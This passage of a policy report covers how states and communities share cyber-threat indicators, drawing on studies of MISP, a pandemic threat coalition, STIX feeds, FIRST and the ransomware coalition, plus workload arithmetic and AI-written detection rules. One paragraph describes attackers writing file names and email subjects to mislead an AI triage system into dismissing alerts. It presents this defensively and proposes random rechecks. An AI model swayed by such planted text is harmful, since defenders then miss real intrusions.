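Losses compound from one step to the next. If each of the first six steps worked 90% of the time, and failures were independent, 53% of useful findings would lead to a change in a system (0.9⁶ = 0.53). Better findings would raise that percentage only if they also made one of the steps easier.

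Many organisations have not fully automated moving the threat data they receive into their security tools. Henttonen and Rajamäki interviewed security experts in Finland's energy, healthcare and transport sectors, and found that a significant share of regional threat data still travels by email and chat, so someone has to transfer it to a security tool. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes MISP users who filter the data when they build blocklists, first removing anything on a "warning list" of entries likely to cause false alarms.

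A recipient's decision about an indicator depends on what it wants the indicator for. Training material from the MISP Project distinguishes finding infected machines from blocking traffic, because false positives have different effects in each case.

Indicator sharing works best when a match reaches someone who can act on it immediately. Mokaddem and colleagues describe accounting systems that regularly import from MISP a list of bank accounts used by fraudsters. An accountant who tries to transfer money to one of these accounts gets a warning before the payment is sent, and can stop it without an analyst having to contact them or seek permission.

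### A volunteer community with 4,000 members

In March 2020, Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Its volunteers used the chat service Slack to share signs of attacks that exploited the pandemic. Anyone could join, and more than 4,000 people and organisations did within three months. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022), in *Helping hands*, joined the coalition openly as researchers to study it. They collected its public blocklist until 1 July 2020, eventually every five minutes, and checked who had acted against the 46,832 domains on it.

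The coalition admitted 738 users to its group for machine-readable indicators, but only 47 submitted anything, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. The two most active contributors said they drew on newly registered domains and public records of web certificates, which anyone can search without having been attacked. Activity on Slack peaked after a week and a half, and by July there were fewer than ten public posts a day.

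About 5% of the domains that users submitted to this coalition reached the blocklist, where they made up about 1% of the entries. Security companies supplied most of the rest. The coalition therefore worked much like an output-only feed, even though it had invited everyone to contribute.

Most user submissions failed because of how the coalition checked them. At first volunteers examined each one by hand, but the coalition soon automated the work with VirusTotal. It listed domains that ten or more of VirusTotal's scanners flagged, dropped those with fewer than four detections, and sent the rest to a human reviewer. Only 23 of the 84 scanners detected more than 5% of the listed domains, so in effect nearly half of those 23 had to flag a new domain before it could be listed without human review.

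This kept false positives low but removed much of what the coalition had set out to find. Domains with a pandemic-related keyword made up 2.6% of the list, slightly fewer than those containing the word "whatsapp". Bouwman and colleagues also searched a large record of internet lookups for domains with pandemic keywords. VirusTotal's scanners gave these results:

| Scanners that flagged the domain | Domains with a pandemic keyword |
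|---|---|
| At least one | 188,305 |
| Four to ten | 5,767 |
| Enough to pass the coalition's automatic check | 610 |

One scanner accounted for 162,406 of the domains in the first row. Many of those may have been harmless, but the coalition had no good way to tell. A tool that let all members vote on doubtful domains became available in June, after most of them had stopped taking part.

Requiring agreement between sources would hold back the newest AI findings, as the opinion score in AIS might hold back the newest indicators. A recipient that can't check a new finding itself has to either trust the producer or wait until others have found the same thing.

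### Who blocked the domains

Before the coalition acted, 58% of the listed domains had been flagged by Google Safe Browsing, which supplies warnings to major web browsers, or switched off by the companies that manage and sell domain names. The share was 25% for domains with pandemic keywords. The coalition was therefore more useful on the pandemic, its original subject, than on ordinary phishing, where established services were usually faster. When Google flagged a domain, it did so before the coalition 96% of the time.

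Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the list helped defenders protect themselves against the other 42%. This is probably true for defenders who relied on browser warnings and takedowns. But at least ten VirusTotal scanners already recognised most of the listed domains, so customers of the companies behind those scanners may have been protected anyway. The list would have mainly helped people without a good commercial product. Many public bodies in poorer states are in that position, so findings already known elsewhere can still be useful to them.

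The clearest evidence of blocking comes from Quad9, a public DNS resolver that blocks lookups of malicious domains. Quad9 blocked as few as 30% of the domains on the coalition's list before it began using the list on 6 May 2020, and almost all of them afterwards. That single decision protected everyone who used the resolver, without requiring them to read indicators or employ analysts.

The researchers could not tell how many attacks this stopped, because they tested Quad9 with their own queries and could not see whether users were trying to visit the domains. Some blocks may have come too late. When the researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their being listed, 71% were unavailable. Some of those sites may have hidden their content from the researchers' browser, but others had probably closed.

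The coalition also rarely removed old entries after a reset in April. It stopped updating the list in December 2020 but left it online, so a resolver that kept loading it would have continued blocking domains whose owners had long since cleaned them up. Recipients need a rule for when a supplier stops sending updates.

Security companies also seem able to act on indicators once they receive them, judging by the experiment with marked files. Galloway and colleagues add that some vendors took hours or days to pass indicators on, which delayed the response.

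### Fields that producers leave empty

How much filtering and triage recipients must do depends partly on what the producer includes. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (2024), Jin, Kim and colleagues collected the STIX data that ten public sources shared between October 2014 and April 2023. They started with 84 STIX-related services, but most were inaccessible, closed or paid, or used STIX data without sharing any. After removing duplicates, they had about 6.4 million objects, an average of 2,063 a day.

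Indicators made up 95% of the objects in STIX 2, the current generation of the format. Producers filled in the fields of these 2.3 million indicators very unevenly:

| Optional information | Share of STIX 2 indicators that include it |
|---|---|
| A written description | 92.7% |
| The kind of activity the indicator reveals | 17.1% |
| The producer's identity | 10.2% |
| A marking, such as a TLP label | 4.2% |
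| An end date | 1.4% |
| The producer's confidence | None |

Most of this context is therefore missing in practice. The older STIX 1 data were better in some respects, since 34% of those indicators included a confidence level and 51% included a producer's name. Descriptions can contain some of the missing facts, but a person or a language model has to read them.

The study's best-known figure is that 0.09% of indicators contained a detection rule. The figure comes from a STIX 1 field meant for such rules. In STIX 2, rules and simple addresses go in the same field, and Jin and colleagues do not report how often that field contained a rule. The figure therefore doesn't establish how rare rules are in current data, although most shared indicators were simple hashes and web addresses.

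Sources shared web addresses much faster than file hashes. They shared 72% of the addresses no later than the day the addresses first appeared on VirusTotal, which is early enough for automatic blocking to help. But the hash of an early sample of WannaCry, the malware behind a worldwide outbreak in 2017, took 96 days to reach one source and 109 days to reach another. The test followed only that file, so recipients may have received hashes of other WannaCry samples sooner.

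Looking up an unfamiliar indicator often doesn't help an analyst. Jin and colleagues checked 163,121 shared domains against VirusTotal and found that 60% were not flagged by any of its scanners. Such a domain could be a mistake, a threat nobody else has found, or a former threat that is now harmless. The analyst has to look for evidence in the recipient's own logs.

Recipients also sent back almost nothing through this format. Of 3.8 million STIX 1 indicators, 116 carried a sighting. The STIX 2 data contained 1,273 sightings, or about one for every 1,800 indicators. Both rates are far below the roughly one per hundred in the MISP community described earlier, although recipients who download from public servers have little reason to reply. The study covers volume, speed, coverage and quality, but has no data on whether any recipient blocked anything.

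Jin and colleagues consider 2,063 objects a day far too few, because a German testing institute records more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs daily. But a small team that has to examine what it receives cannot keep up with even 2,063 a day.

### How users rate MISP

More than 6,000 organisations use MISP, but before 2021 hardly anyone had studied what it was like to use. Stojkovski, Lenzini and colleagues surveyed 74 people, 66 of them with an engineering or technical background, for *What's in a Cyber Threat Intelligence sharing platform?* (2021). Sixty-four participants rated the software on pairs of opposite words, from −3 to +3. In a separate part of the study, the researchers asked participants to complete sentences such as "The problem with MISP is …".

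Users rated MISP as good (2.4) and valuable (2.3), but slightly more complicated than easy (−0.3). It scored 0.51 for how easy it was to understand and learn, which put it in the worst quarter of 452 products rated with the same questionnaire. It ranked in the top tenth for how exciting and motivating it was to use. One participant felt "overwhelmed with the amount and type of data", and another wrote that MISP was "not suitable for non techies".

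The researchers had no list of MISP users to sample from, a problem they discuss in *Methodological Challenges In Investigating the UX of CTI Data Sharing Platforms* (2021), so they recruited at MISP training events. An online version of the survey got 12 responses, and two companies that had agreed to take part never followed up. People who attend training are probably keener than average, which would raise motivation scores, and some had never used MISP, which would lower scores for ease of use. The sample would also miss any organisation that had given up on MISP.

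The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether a clearer design would lead to faster blocking. Of the 74 participants, 13 had previously attended a MISP course. The training burden is relevant to an international offer because a state that received a feed and a server without training would be relying on its staff to teach themselves.

Stojkovski and colleagues also warn that users who can't tell who will see their data may share too much or too little. Someone unsure whether a sighting will reach a foreign government has good reason not to send it.

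### What experts want from a source

Zibak, Sauerwein and Simpson (2021), in *Threat Intelligence Quality Dimensions for Research and Practice*, asked what recipients mean by quality. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and can revise their views as results come in. They first drew 32 possible dimensions from 22 academic papers and reduced these to seven. They then interviewed 30 experts in seven European countries, revised the list in response, and asked the same experts to rate and rank the revised dimensions.

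The panel ranked the dimensions separately for threat data, such as lists of indicators, and for threat intelligence, meaning an analyst's assessment with advice:

| Rank | Threat data | Threat intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timeliness | Relevance |
| 2 | Relevance | Actionability |
| 3 | Interoperability | Timeliness |
| 4 | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| 5 | Actionability | Source reliability |
| 6 | Source reliability | Interoperability |
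| 7 | Provenance | Provenance |

Interoperability means that the recipient's tools can load the material. Provenance means that the recipient can trace where the material came from and how it was produced. Actionability means that the recipient can act on it without further analysis.

Accuracy came fourth in both lists, although all 30 experts agreed that good threat intelligence requires it. They didn't expect it to be perfect. A correct report still wastes the recipient's time if it's about software the recipient doesn't use, which is also why paying customers wanted small, carefully chosen feeds.

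The ranking might be different in a small ministry. Twenty-three of the experts worked for organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and 20 of the organisations had a security operations centre, a team that watches for attacks. Such organisations can rank actionability fifth for raw data because their own staff can do the analysis, but a ministry with no analysts can only use findings that need no analysis.

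Foreign producers would find it difficult to make their findings relevant to a state. The experts blamed irrelevant intelligence mostly on producers who had not understood what the customer needed, but they also said many customers couldn't explain their needs. To tailor its findings, a producer would have to know which software, suppliers and systems the state depends on. That list would be very useful to an attacker, and some states would hesitate to give it to a foreign government or company.

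The panel removed two dimensions that the academic papers had included, completeness and uniqueness. It dropped completeness because nobody expected a full picture from a single source and waiting for one would cause delay. As for uniqueness, most of the experts saw little value in a finding merely because no one else had it, and they said that single-source intelligence often needed further investigation in case the analysis was faulty.

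New AI findings would meet the same doubt. The experts accepted that a producer with unique sources or capabilities could deliver reliable findings that others lacked, but they thought this applied mostly to government intelligence agencies. They also trusted national agencies and national CSIRTs more than new vendors. Recipients might therefore act sooner on the same AI findings if they came through a CSIRT they already know.

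Few of the organisations could measure whether the intelligence they received helped. Most of the people Zibak and colleagues spoke to had no specific process for filtering and evaluating intelligence by these dimensions. The panel suggested measuring the share of items that led recipients to change their defences, with a tag linking each change to its source. That would be a good measure for an AI agreement, but someone would have to add the tags, and the experts warned that security teams were already short of staff. Some also said that few vendors collected feedback, and that the process was slow when they did.

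### Five analysts and 2,000 items a day

Suppose a national CSIRT with five analysts receives 2,000 items a day, close to the daily average in the public STIX data. After meetings, training and leave, each analyst has six hours a day, five days a week, for this work. That gives the team 150 hours a week, or about 21 hours for each day's items. If they looked at every item, they could spend 39 seconds on each.

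Software can do the first part. About 38% of objects in the public data were duplicates, and at that rate, removing duplicates would leave about 1,240 items. If the mix also matched the public data, these would include 1,180 indicators, 30 written reports and 3 vulnerability reports. Most of the rest would be links between objects.

The remaining figures are invented. A warning list removes 60 of the indicators, and the team's tools search government logs for the other 1,120. Each indicator stays active for 30 days, so the tools are looking for 33,600 at any time. If one in 400 matches something on a given day, the analysts get 84 matches, of which two are real intrusions:

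| Task | Number a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check matches | 84 | 15 minutes | 21 |
| Read written reports | 30 | 10 minutes | 5 |
| Find and inform the users of flawed software | 3 | 2 hours | 6 |
| Respond to real intrusions | 2 | 4 hours | 8 |
| Total | | | 40 |

The team has about half the time it needs. Checking the matches would take all the time it has, leaving nobody to respond to the two intrusions the checks had found.

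The analysts could shorten the lifetime of indicators to seven days. That would cut the matches to about 20 a day and the total work to 24 hours, which the team could nearly manage. But they could then miss longer-lasting threats, such as the domains that some state-linked groups use for months. The team could also load the domains directly into a resolver, as Quad9 did, and review only matches in older logs. It would then depend on the producer's accuracy and need someone to take calls about wrongly blocked domains.

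Working hours add another delay. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times would take 168 of the team's 200 paid hours a week. If everyone works office hours instead, an alert that arrives at 18:00 on Friday waits 63 hours, until 09:00 on Monday.

Another problem is alert fatigue, in which people who see many false alarms take less care over each one. In this example, 82 of the 84 matches are false, so an analyst who closed every match unread would be right 98% of the time. An analyst who checked them all properly would find a real intrusion about every second shift. Complaints about overload are common in the studies of users, and AIS officials said that participants had trouble picking out relevant items. But neither the MISP survey nor the Delphi panel measured how long analysts took or how many real attacks they missed as false alarms increased, so the size of the effect on indicator sharing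 remains uncertain.

### Could AI do the triage?

An obvious reply is that the recipient could use AI too. If an AI system did the first check of each match and left an analyst one minute of work instead of fifteen, the five analysts could just about cope:

| Case | Hours of work a day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| People check every match | 40 | 10 |
| AI does the first check | 20 | 5 |
| AI does the first check, and three times as much arrives | 61 | 15 |

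An AI system could make some mistakes and still miss fewer intrusions than overworked analysts would. Two real intrusions a day make 730 a year. If the system wrongly dismissed 5% of them, the team would miss about 37. If analysts left half the matches unread, and the real intrusions were spread evenly across all the matches, they would miss 365.

But the producer can't triage matches in advance. As with the remote administration tool described earlier, the facts that distinguish an intruder from the help desk are in the recipient's logs. Those logs have to be read after the match occurs, so the recipient needs a tool it can run or call on, in addition to the producer's output.

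The value of the offer depends heavily on how capable the triage tool must be. If a modest model can sort most matches, a state could give up frontier development, run the modest model on its own computers and still get much of the benefit of the shared findings. The agreement would only have to permit this and perhaps pay for it. If good triage needs a frontier model, a state that receives only outputs will keep falling behind in sorting them as their number grows. The studies of sharing communities can't show which is the case, because their data predate capable AI triage.

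Attackers would also adapt. They control some of the text that ends up in logs, such as file names and email subjects, and could write it to mislead an AI system into closing the alert. A state using an older model would probably be easier to fool, and it might not notice, because nobody would be reading the matches its model dismissed. To catch these errors, the state could have analysts recheck a random sample of dismissed matches each week.

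In the third row of the table, everything is assumed to grow in proportion, including the number of real intrusions found. With AI, checking takes 4 hours, but reading reports takes 15 hours, work on flawed software takes 18 and incident response takes 24. AI could shorten the reading as well. Much of the remaining time goes to persuading a hospital to take a system offline, finding the one contractor who can update a tax database, or reaching a minister's office by phone. The legal power to disconnect a government computer without asking first would save a team more of this time than a better model would.

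## Sharing between governments: cases

A warning from abroad is useful only if someone in the receiving state can receive it, usually the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel 2025), a policy brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists 145 states that had a national team in August 2025, which leaves 48 UN members without one. Coverage was 96% in Europe, 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania.

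Regional bodies can help some networks that have no other response team available. AfricaCERT, a forum of African response teams, can act as a "CSIRT of last resort" for such networks in its region. It would still have to find the owner of each affected computer and persuade them to act, in a country where it has no legal authority.

Some national teams coordinate the response for the whole country, while others cover only the government or a few sectors. A finding about a private hospital may therefore reach a team that isn't responsible for hospitals.

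Dominioni and Hinkel interviewed or surveyed 12 national CSIRTs, including those of Canada, Russia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka. They describe teams that share only in return for something, or that answer a request for help only once the incident is spreading to their own networks. Other obstacles include slow approval procedures, language barriers, outdated tools and the departure of the one employee whom foreign colleagues knew. Their brief does not say how many teams reported each problem, so it doesn't show which were most common.

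### A free daily report for almost every country

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, provides the closest existing equivalent to an output-only offer. It scans the internet and sends each national CSIRT a free daily report on machines in its country that appear to be infected or dangerously exposed. Shadowserver wrote, some time after December 2021, that it was supplying 132 national CSIRTs covering 173 countries and territories. It wanted to supply every country that had "the capacity to receive it".

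These reports leave the recipient less work than a list of malicious domains does, because they identify the affected address and the CSIRT doesn't have to search anyone's logs. The CSIRT still has to find out who uses the address, usually by asking an internet provider, and get that person to repair the machine. A day's delay matters little for a server that has been exposed for months, but it could be too long for one that attackers are breaking into that morning.

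Shadowserver gave its reports away, but it still needed national contacts to receive them. In an earlier appeal, it asked the public to help it find contacts in countries including Algeria, Angola, Burundi, Cameroon, Malawi and Mali. By August 2025, Algeria, Cameroon and Malawi were on Dominioni and Hinkel's list of states with a national team, but Angola, Burundi and Mali were not. The appeal also asked data centres in Africa and the Indo-Pacific to host sensors, so Shadowserver also wanted more evidence from the countries that were hardest to reach.

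The British government paid for much of this outreach. An AI agreement would probably need a similar outreach budget, because the producer of the findings can't assume that each state will have someone ready to receive them.

### What membership of FIRST gives a national team

FIRST, the membership body that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, has grown steadily:

| Date | Teams | Countries | Teams per country |
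|---|---|---|---|
| Undated early flyer | 307 | 67 | 4.6 |
| 2017 | 387 | 83 | 4.7 |
| 2019 | 492 | 92 | 5.3 |
| January 2026 | More than 820 | More than 110 | About 7.5 |

The first two rows come from FIRST, the third from FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei* and the last from SecurityBrief's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Since 2019, the number of teams has risen by about two-thirds and the number of countries by about a fifth, so most new teams are probably from countries that already had one. Companies such as Google and Airbus also have teams in FIRST, so the number of teams is a poor measure of how many governments it reaches.

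To join FIRST, a team needs two existing members to sponsor it and then a site visit (FIRST, 2017). The early flyer listed an annual fee of $2,000 and offered financial help to some teams. A new team in a poor country may find it harder to get sponsors than money, since it has to know two members before joining, and joining is how it would meet them. But the sponsorship requirement also gives members a reason to trust warnings from teams they don't know.

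Membership gives a team contacts, working groups, training and access to a platform for exchanging information on malware, but does not entitle it to any particular finding. How quickly a warning arrives depends on whether the member that has it thinks to send it, and members can always withhold what they consider secret. Some of the work relies on volunteers. A working group that helps civil society organisations with threat intelligence restarted in 2026 after what FIRST called an involuntary hibernation, and was applying for a grant to hire staff because volunteers' free time varied too much.

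FIRST also helps teams use what they receive. In 2025 its Actioning Alerts and Advisories project, again with British funding, provided technical training, guidance on threat intelligence and mentoring in incident communication to the national CSIRTs of the Bahamas, Cameroon, Malawi and Trinidad and Tobago. FIRST's trainers ran more than 33 sessions worldwide that year, and an exercise in Ghana brought together more than 60 people from 21 institutions. In 2026 FIRST began another programme with the West African bloc ECOWAS and the German government. Klée Aiken, who directs this work, told SecurityBrief that such collaborations "aren't plug-and-play".

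These figures measure activity. SecurityBrief does not report a more useful result, the share of alerts that the Malawian team acted on before and after the training. Still, funders have concluded that some national teams need help with alerts they already get for free. Cameroon and Malawi had both been on Shadowserver's list of missing contacts, so their difficulty seems to have moved from receiving findings to acting on them.

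### When sanctions and war cut off a member

In May 2019 the US Department of Commerce restricted American companies' business with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. After taking legal advice on a later change to US export rules, FIRST reluctantly suspended Huawei's membership that September. Its director told FierceTelecom that Huawei should be able to take part, and FIRST warned in a public statement that regulation affecting cooperation could put "the stability and security of the internet" at risk (quoted in TechNode, 2019).

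The suspension cut off Huawei's access to the working groups where members discuss threats and to the automated malware platform. According to FierceTelecom, the Wall Street Journal reported that this could make it harder for the company to fix holes in its own systems. Slower fixes would also affect its customers, including telephone companies in countries with no part in the dispute. Researchers could still send reports to Huawei directly.

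FIRST called the suspension temporary, but it has lasted. TF-CSIRT, a community of European response teams, accredits teams and keeps a directory of them. Its entry for Huawei, last changed in November 2025, records that Huawei has not been a FIRST member since 2 September 2019. TF-CSIRT also declined to accredit Huawei's team in 2020 and 2024. In 2021, however, Huawei became a full member of the network that AfricaCERT runs with response teams from Islamic countries.

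TF-CSIRT suspended the accreditation of RU-CERT, one of Russia's oldest response teams, on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. TF-CSIRT's directory still lists the suspension. FIRST acted about a month later. In *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), Kaspersky ICS CERT, the Russian security company's industrial team, said it had received a letter from FIRST temporarily suspending it. The team objected that the decision undermines trust between experts, but it didn't say what reason FIRST gave.

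The fullest list of the suspended teams comes from CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet hostile to the decision. It includes RU-CERT, the Bank of Russia's response centre, and several commercial teams. The magazine also reports that Belarus was treated the same way, but doesn't name a Belarusian team. It is unclear whether the suspensions still stand. In August 2026, the third-party directory Ransomware.live still listed several of these Russian teams, citing FIRST. The TF-CSIRT directory also lists RU-CERT as a full FIRST member, but that entry was last updated in December 2021, before the war.

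An AI agreement could face both situations. The Huawei case is more troubling for a recipient, because FIRST wanted to keep sharing but concluded that one country's law prevented it. A US-based producer could likewise want to keep its promise to a recipient that the US government had just sanctioned. Only the US government could solve this, by exempting defensive findings from sanctions in advance.

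The suspensions also deprived FIRST's remaining members of whatever the Russian central bank's team might have told them about attacks on banks. Under output-only sharing, the recipient would supply little or nothing, so a producer could cut it off and lose almost nothing.

A voluntary UN norm recognises the importance of exchange between national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs), and a UN group of government experts said in 2021 that governments should not politicise these teams. Digital Watch's *CSIRTs* (2023) reports that CSIRT leaders on a panel in 2023 nevertheless named political polarisation, sanctions and scarce resources as obstacles to their work.

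### The ransomware coalition's three platforms

The International Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI) is a coalition of governments, founded in 2021, that cooperates against criminals who lock victims' data and demand payment. A government applies with a letter of intent, and existing members then have 14 days to object, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 The International Counter Ransomware Initiative*. This is easier than finding sponsors to join FIRST. The coalition grew from 35 partners in 2022 to 60 in May 2024, according to The Jewish Press (2024). The membership list in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Convenes Fourth Global Gathering to Counter Ransomware* (2024) includes Egypt, Papua New Guinea and Sierra Leone, but not Russia.

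Members can share information in three places:

| Platform | Who runs it | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| A MISP server | Lithuania, later with Belgium | Indicators and malware information |
| Crystal Ball | Israel and the United Arab Emirates, on Microsoft technology | Databases, online coordination and contact lists |
| CRI portal | Australia | A forum in which members can ask for help |

Israel announced Crystal Ball in June 2023 (Al-Monitor, *UAE, Israel launch global initiative to fight cyberattacks*, 2023). In November, the coalition launched it and the MISP server, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Convenes Third Global Gathering to Counter Ransomware* (2023) said both would let members share threat indicators "rapidly".

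Evidence of use is thin and comes from participants. In May 2024 more than ten nations, roughly a sixth of the coalition, were actively using Crystal Ball, according to LatestLY's *UAE Participates in Meeting on International Counter Ransomware Initiative in San Francisco*. Its operators hoped to connect the rest by the end of the year. In October, the White House's *International Counter Ransomware Initiative 2024 Joint Statement* (2024) still described the benefits in the future tense, saying the platforms "will allow" members to share easily. A thesis by Nabilla lists among its references a November notice from Israel's cyber directorate on Crystal Ball's first operational deployment. None of these accounts gives the number of indicators shared, a typical delay or an example of an attack that a member stopped.

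The coalition has at least survived a change of government in Washington. The Biden White House hosted or promoted the first four summits, and the fifth took place in Singapore in October 2025. The platforms are in Lithuania, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia, so members do not need an American server, although Crystal Ball relies on an American company.

*Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise* (Flores Bustamante and Vish, 2026) describes an exercise at the Singapore summit in which about 20 government bodies and 10 private organisations spent three and a half hours discussing an invented gang that attacked companies in several countries through their IT suppliers. The private participants saw a clear gap between what governments share and what defenders want. Defenders wanted indicators, data from affected computers and an explanation of how the attackers first got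 in. Participants also recommended using existing platforms such as MISP, two years after the coalition had launched its own MISP server.

Several governments, by contrast, preferred a rough report immediately to a finished one much later. One said that encouraging victims to send interim reports had substantially improved the information it received. Both sides worried about "flooding the zone" with material that lacked context, and about withholding details that someone would later need.

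Recipients can reasonably ask for both speed and accuracy because the two matter for different uses. An official deciding whether to wake a minister can work with a rough report and ask questions, which a firewall can't do. An AI producer could send the same finding twice, first as a provisional alert for people and then, once confirmed, as an indicator for machines.

The exercise was a discussion among invited participants, run by a think tank that advises the coalition, so it produced preferences and complaints but no measurements. Its most practical advice was for members to first clarify what they want to do with shared information. For example, a state that wants to protect its hospitals needs different findings from one that wants to arrest the attackers.

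### What allies keep back

Military and European networks share more readily because their members already have political commitments to each other. MISP began in the Belgian armed forces, and NATO's incident response team helped with its early development. The national CSIRTs of European Union members have their own network, which Dominioni and Hinkel cite as an example of regional cooperation. These groups are an easier case than an AI agreement, whose recipients might include states that the producers regard as rivals.

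AIS, the American exchange examined earlier, also has foreign government partners. DHS OIG does not say how many, and its yearly counts group them with companies and local authorities. CISA passes indicators on automatically in real time and conceals who supplied them, so a foreign partner gets them quickly but often can't judge the source.

Foreign partners also get less than American agencies, because the federal collection is closed to them and some agencies prefer to contribute only to it. In 2023 the public collection held about 98% as many items as the federal one. In 2024, excluding items from the company that supplied most of both collections, it held about 60% as many. The figures don't show whether the missing items were more valuable than the rest.

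Secrecy can also remove the details from a warning that governments share. In 2022 the United States and its allies warned that Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Russian State-Sponsored and Criminal Cyber Threats to Critical Infrastructure* opens with four immediate actions: install updates, require a second proof of identity at login, monitor remote access and train users. This was good advice for anyone, but it would have been equally good a year earlier. The new intelligence was about Russian plans, and a power company could not tell from the opening whether it was a target.

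The allies had a reason to be vague, since anyone could read the published warning, including the Russian government. For each finding, a producer of AI findings would likewise have to choose between telling one state exactly which server the attackers had entered and telling a hundred states to check their servers. A state that the producer trusted little would mostly get the general warnings.

### Protective DNS leaves less to do

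Through its Einstein 3 Accelerated system, CISA tried to protect civilian federal agencies using classified indicators without showing them the indicators. The system detected and blocked attacks on the agencies' networks. CISA shut it down in December 2023, while it was giving up classified indicators, and replaced it with a protective DNS service.

A protective DNS service is a resolver that, like Quad9, blocks lookups of malicious domains. The provider keeps the list, so the customer receives protection and may never see the indicators. The table compares this with sharing the same malicious domain as data, using the seven steps that follow delivery:

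| Step | The ministry receives the domain as an indicator | The ministry uses protective DNS |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | Sets up a TAXII client or MISP | Directs its network to the provider's resolver |
| Filter | Removes stale and harmless entries | The provider does this |
| Match | Searches its own traffic and logs | The provider does this at each lookup |
| Triage | Has an analyst assess each match | Examines computers that made blocked lookups |
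| Decide | Chooses whether to block | The provider chooses, under agreed rules |
| Change a system | Updates its firewall or resolver | Cleans any infected computer |
| Report back | Sends a sighting | The provider has already seen the lookup |

In the earlier arithmetic, 53% of useful findings led to a change when each of six steps worked 90% of the time. Suppose the ministry still has a 90% chance of connecting properly, but the provider carries out each of the other five steps needed for a block with 99% reliability. About 86% of useful findings would then lead to a block (0.9 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.86). The 99% is invented, but Quad9 did block almost every domain on the coronavirus coalition's list once it began using the list.

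The block also takes effect as soon as the provider updates its list, even if nobody is on duty at the ministry. But a blocked lookup often means that a computer is already infected, and somebody will have to clean it later.

Protective DNS doesn't stop malware that contacts an IP address directly or uses a different resolver, and it can't repair a flaw in a tax office's software. A foreign operator would also see every domain that a ministry's staff looked up, which could reveal whom its diplomats were dealing with. Output-only sharing avoids this exposure, because a recipient can load a list without disclosing anything.

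A political change would also affect the recipient sooner with a resolver than with a feed. If a resolver stops answering, computers can't find websites or mail servers until someone switches them to another resolver, whereas a recipient whose feed stops still has its old indicators. A hostile provider could also use the resolver to block a newspaper's website. CISA's service protects agencies of its own government, so it has never had to withstand a dispute between supplier and customer states.

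The producer could avoid these risks and keep most of the benefit by sending its list to the national CSIRT, which would run one protective resolver for the whole government. The lookups would stay in the country, and the ministries would have little to do. The CSIRT would need engineers to keep the resolver running and would have to handle complaints about wrongly blocked sites, but this would take far fewer people than separate teams in every ministry.

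### Which governments heard about AI cyber capabilities

AI developers began making similar choices about foreign governments in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) sets out who was included by early June:

| Body | What it received |
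|---|---|
| US government agencies | Access to Mythos |
| UK AI Security Institute | Access to Mythos, followed by a public evaluation |
| European Union | An offer of access to Mythos after talks |
| European Commission | Access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system | An agreement by Anthropic to brief it, according to reports |

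OpenAI also offered access to cyber defenders whose identities it had verified. Most other governments and central banks did not get access, and Chatham House warned that they could come to depend on American companies for their security.

Nearly all of these arrangements gave access to a model, which is more than an output-only agreement would provide. The planned briefing of the Financial Stability Board comes closer to a warning, but a central bank can't learn which of its servers to fix from a briefing about general risks. Google published a warning of an actual attack when it reported that criminals had used AI to find a software flaw. Any state could read that report, including those with no relationship with Google.

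The governments that heard first had technical institutes able to test a model, or a market large enough to give them influence. Chatham House advises the others to negotiate as a group and to build on the network through which the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and others discuss AI risks, although that network was not designed for political action. Negotiating together could get these states onto the list of recipients, but they would still need someone to receive what is shared, and several of the states without access to the models also have no national CSIRT.

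## Controlled tests of AI-written rules, threat reports and patches

A government without access to the leading models would have to use AI findings as delivered, with no one available who knew how the system had produced them. Tests from 2025 and 2026 help show whether the findings would be good enough for that. Researchers compared AI-written detection rules with experts' rules, had models read threat reports, and checked whether AI-written patches fixed the flaws.

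### One detection rule, line by line

Suricata is a free tool that inspects network traffic, and its rules are plain text. A rule for the invented domain from the hospital example could look like this, modelled on a real one in *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), by Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, and split over several lines for easier reading:

```
alert dns $HOME_NET any -> any any (
  msg:"Fake parcel-delivery domain";
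  dns.query;
  content:"parcel-notice.example"; nocase; endswith;
  classtype:trojan-activity;
  sid:1000001; rev:1;
)
```

- The first line makes Suricata raise an alert, and limits the rule to domain lookups that come from the recipient's network. `$HOME_NET` stands for the recipient's own addresses, which the recipient has to fill in.
- `msg` is the text that an analyst will see.
- `dns.query` limits the search to the domain name in the lookup.
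- `content` is the text to find. `nocase` ignores capital letters, and `endswith` means that the name must end with this text. The rule therefore also catches mail.parcel-notice.example, but it would wrongly match an unrelated domain such as myparcel-notice.example.
- `classtype` puts the alert in a category, while `sid` and `rev` number the rule and its version.

A producer abroad can write all of this except the value of `$HOME_NET`. If the recipient leaves a hospital's addresses out, the rule will load without an error but never match that hospital's traffic.

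### How AI rules compare with experts' rules

Ur Rehman and colleagues gave several AI systems recordings of network traffic from real malware and had them write Suricata rules. They then compared the alerts with those from Emerging Threats Open, a free set of rules that experts maintain. Precision here is the share of an AI system's alerts that fell on traffic the expert rules also flagged. Recall is the share of that traffic that the AI system's rules caught. These are the results for 200 recordings:

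| System | Model | Precision | Recall | Alerts for each expert alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleAutoPilot | Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 83% | 1.5 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 54% | 97% | 11.0 |
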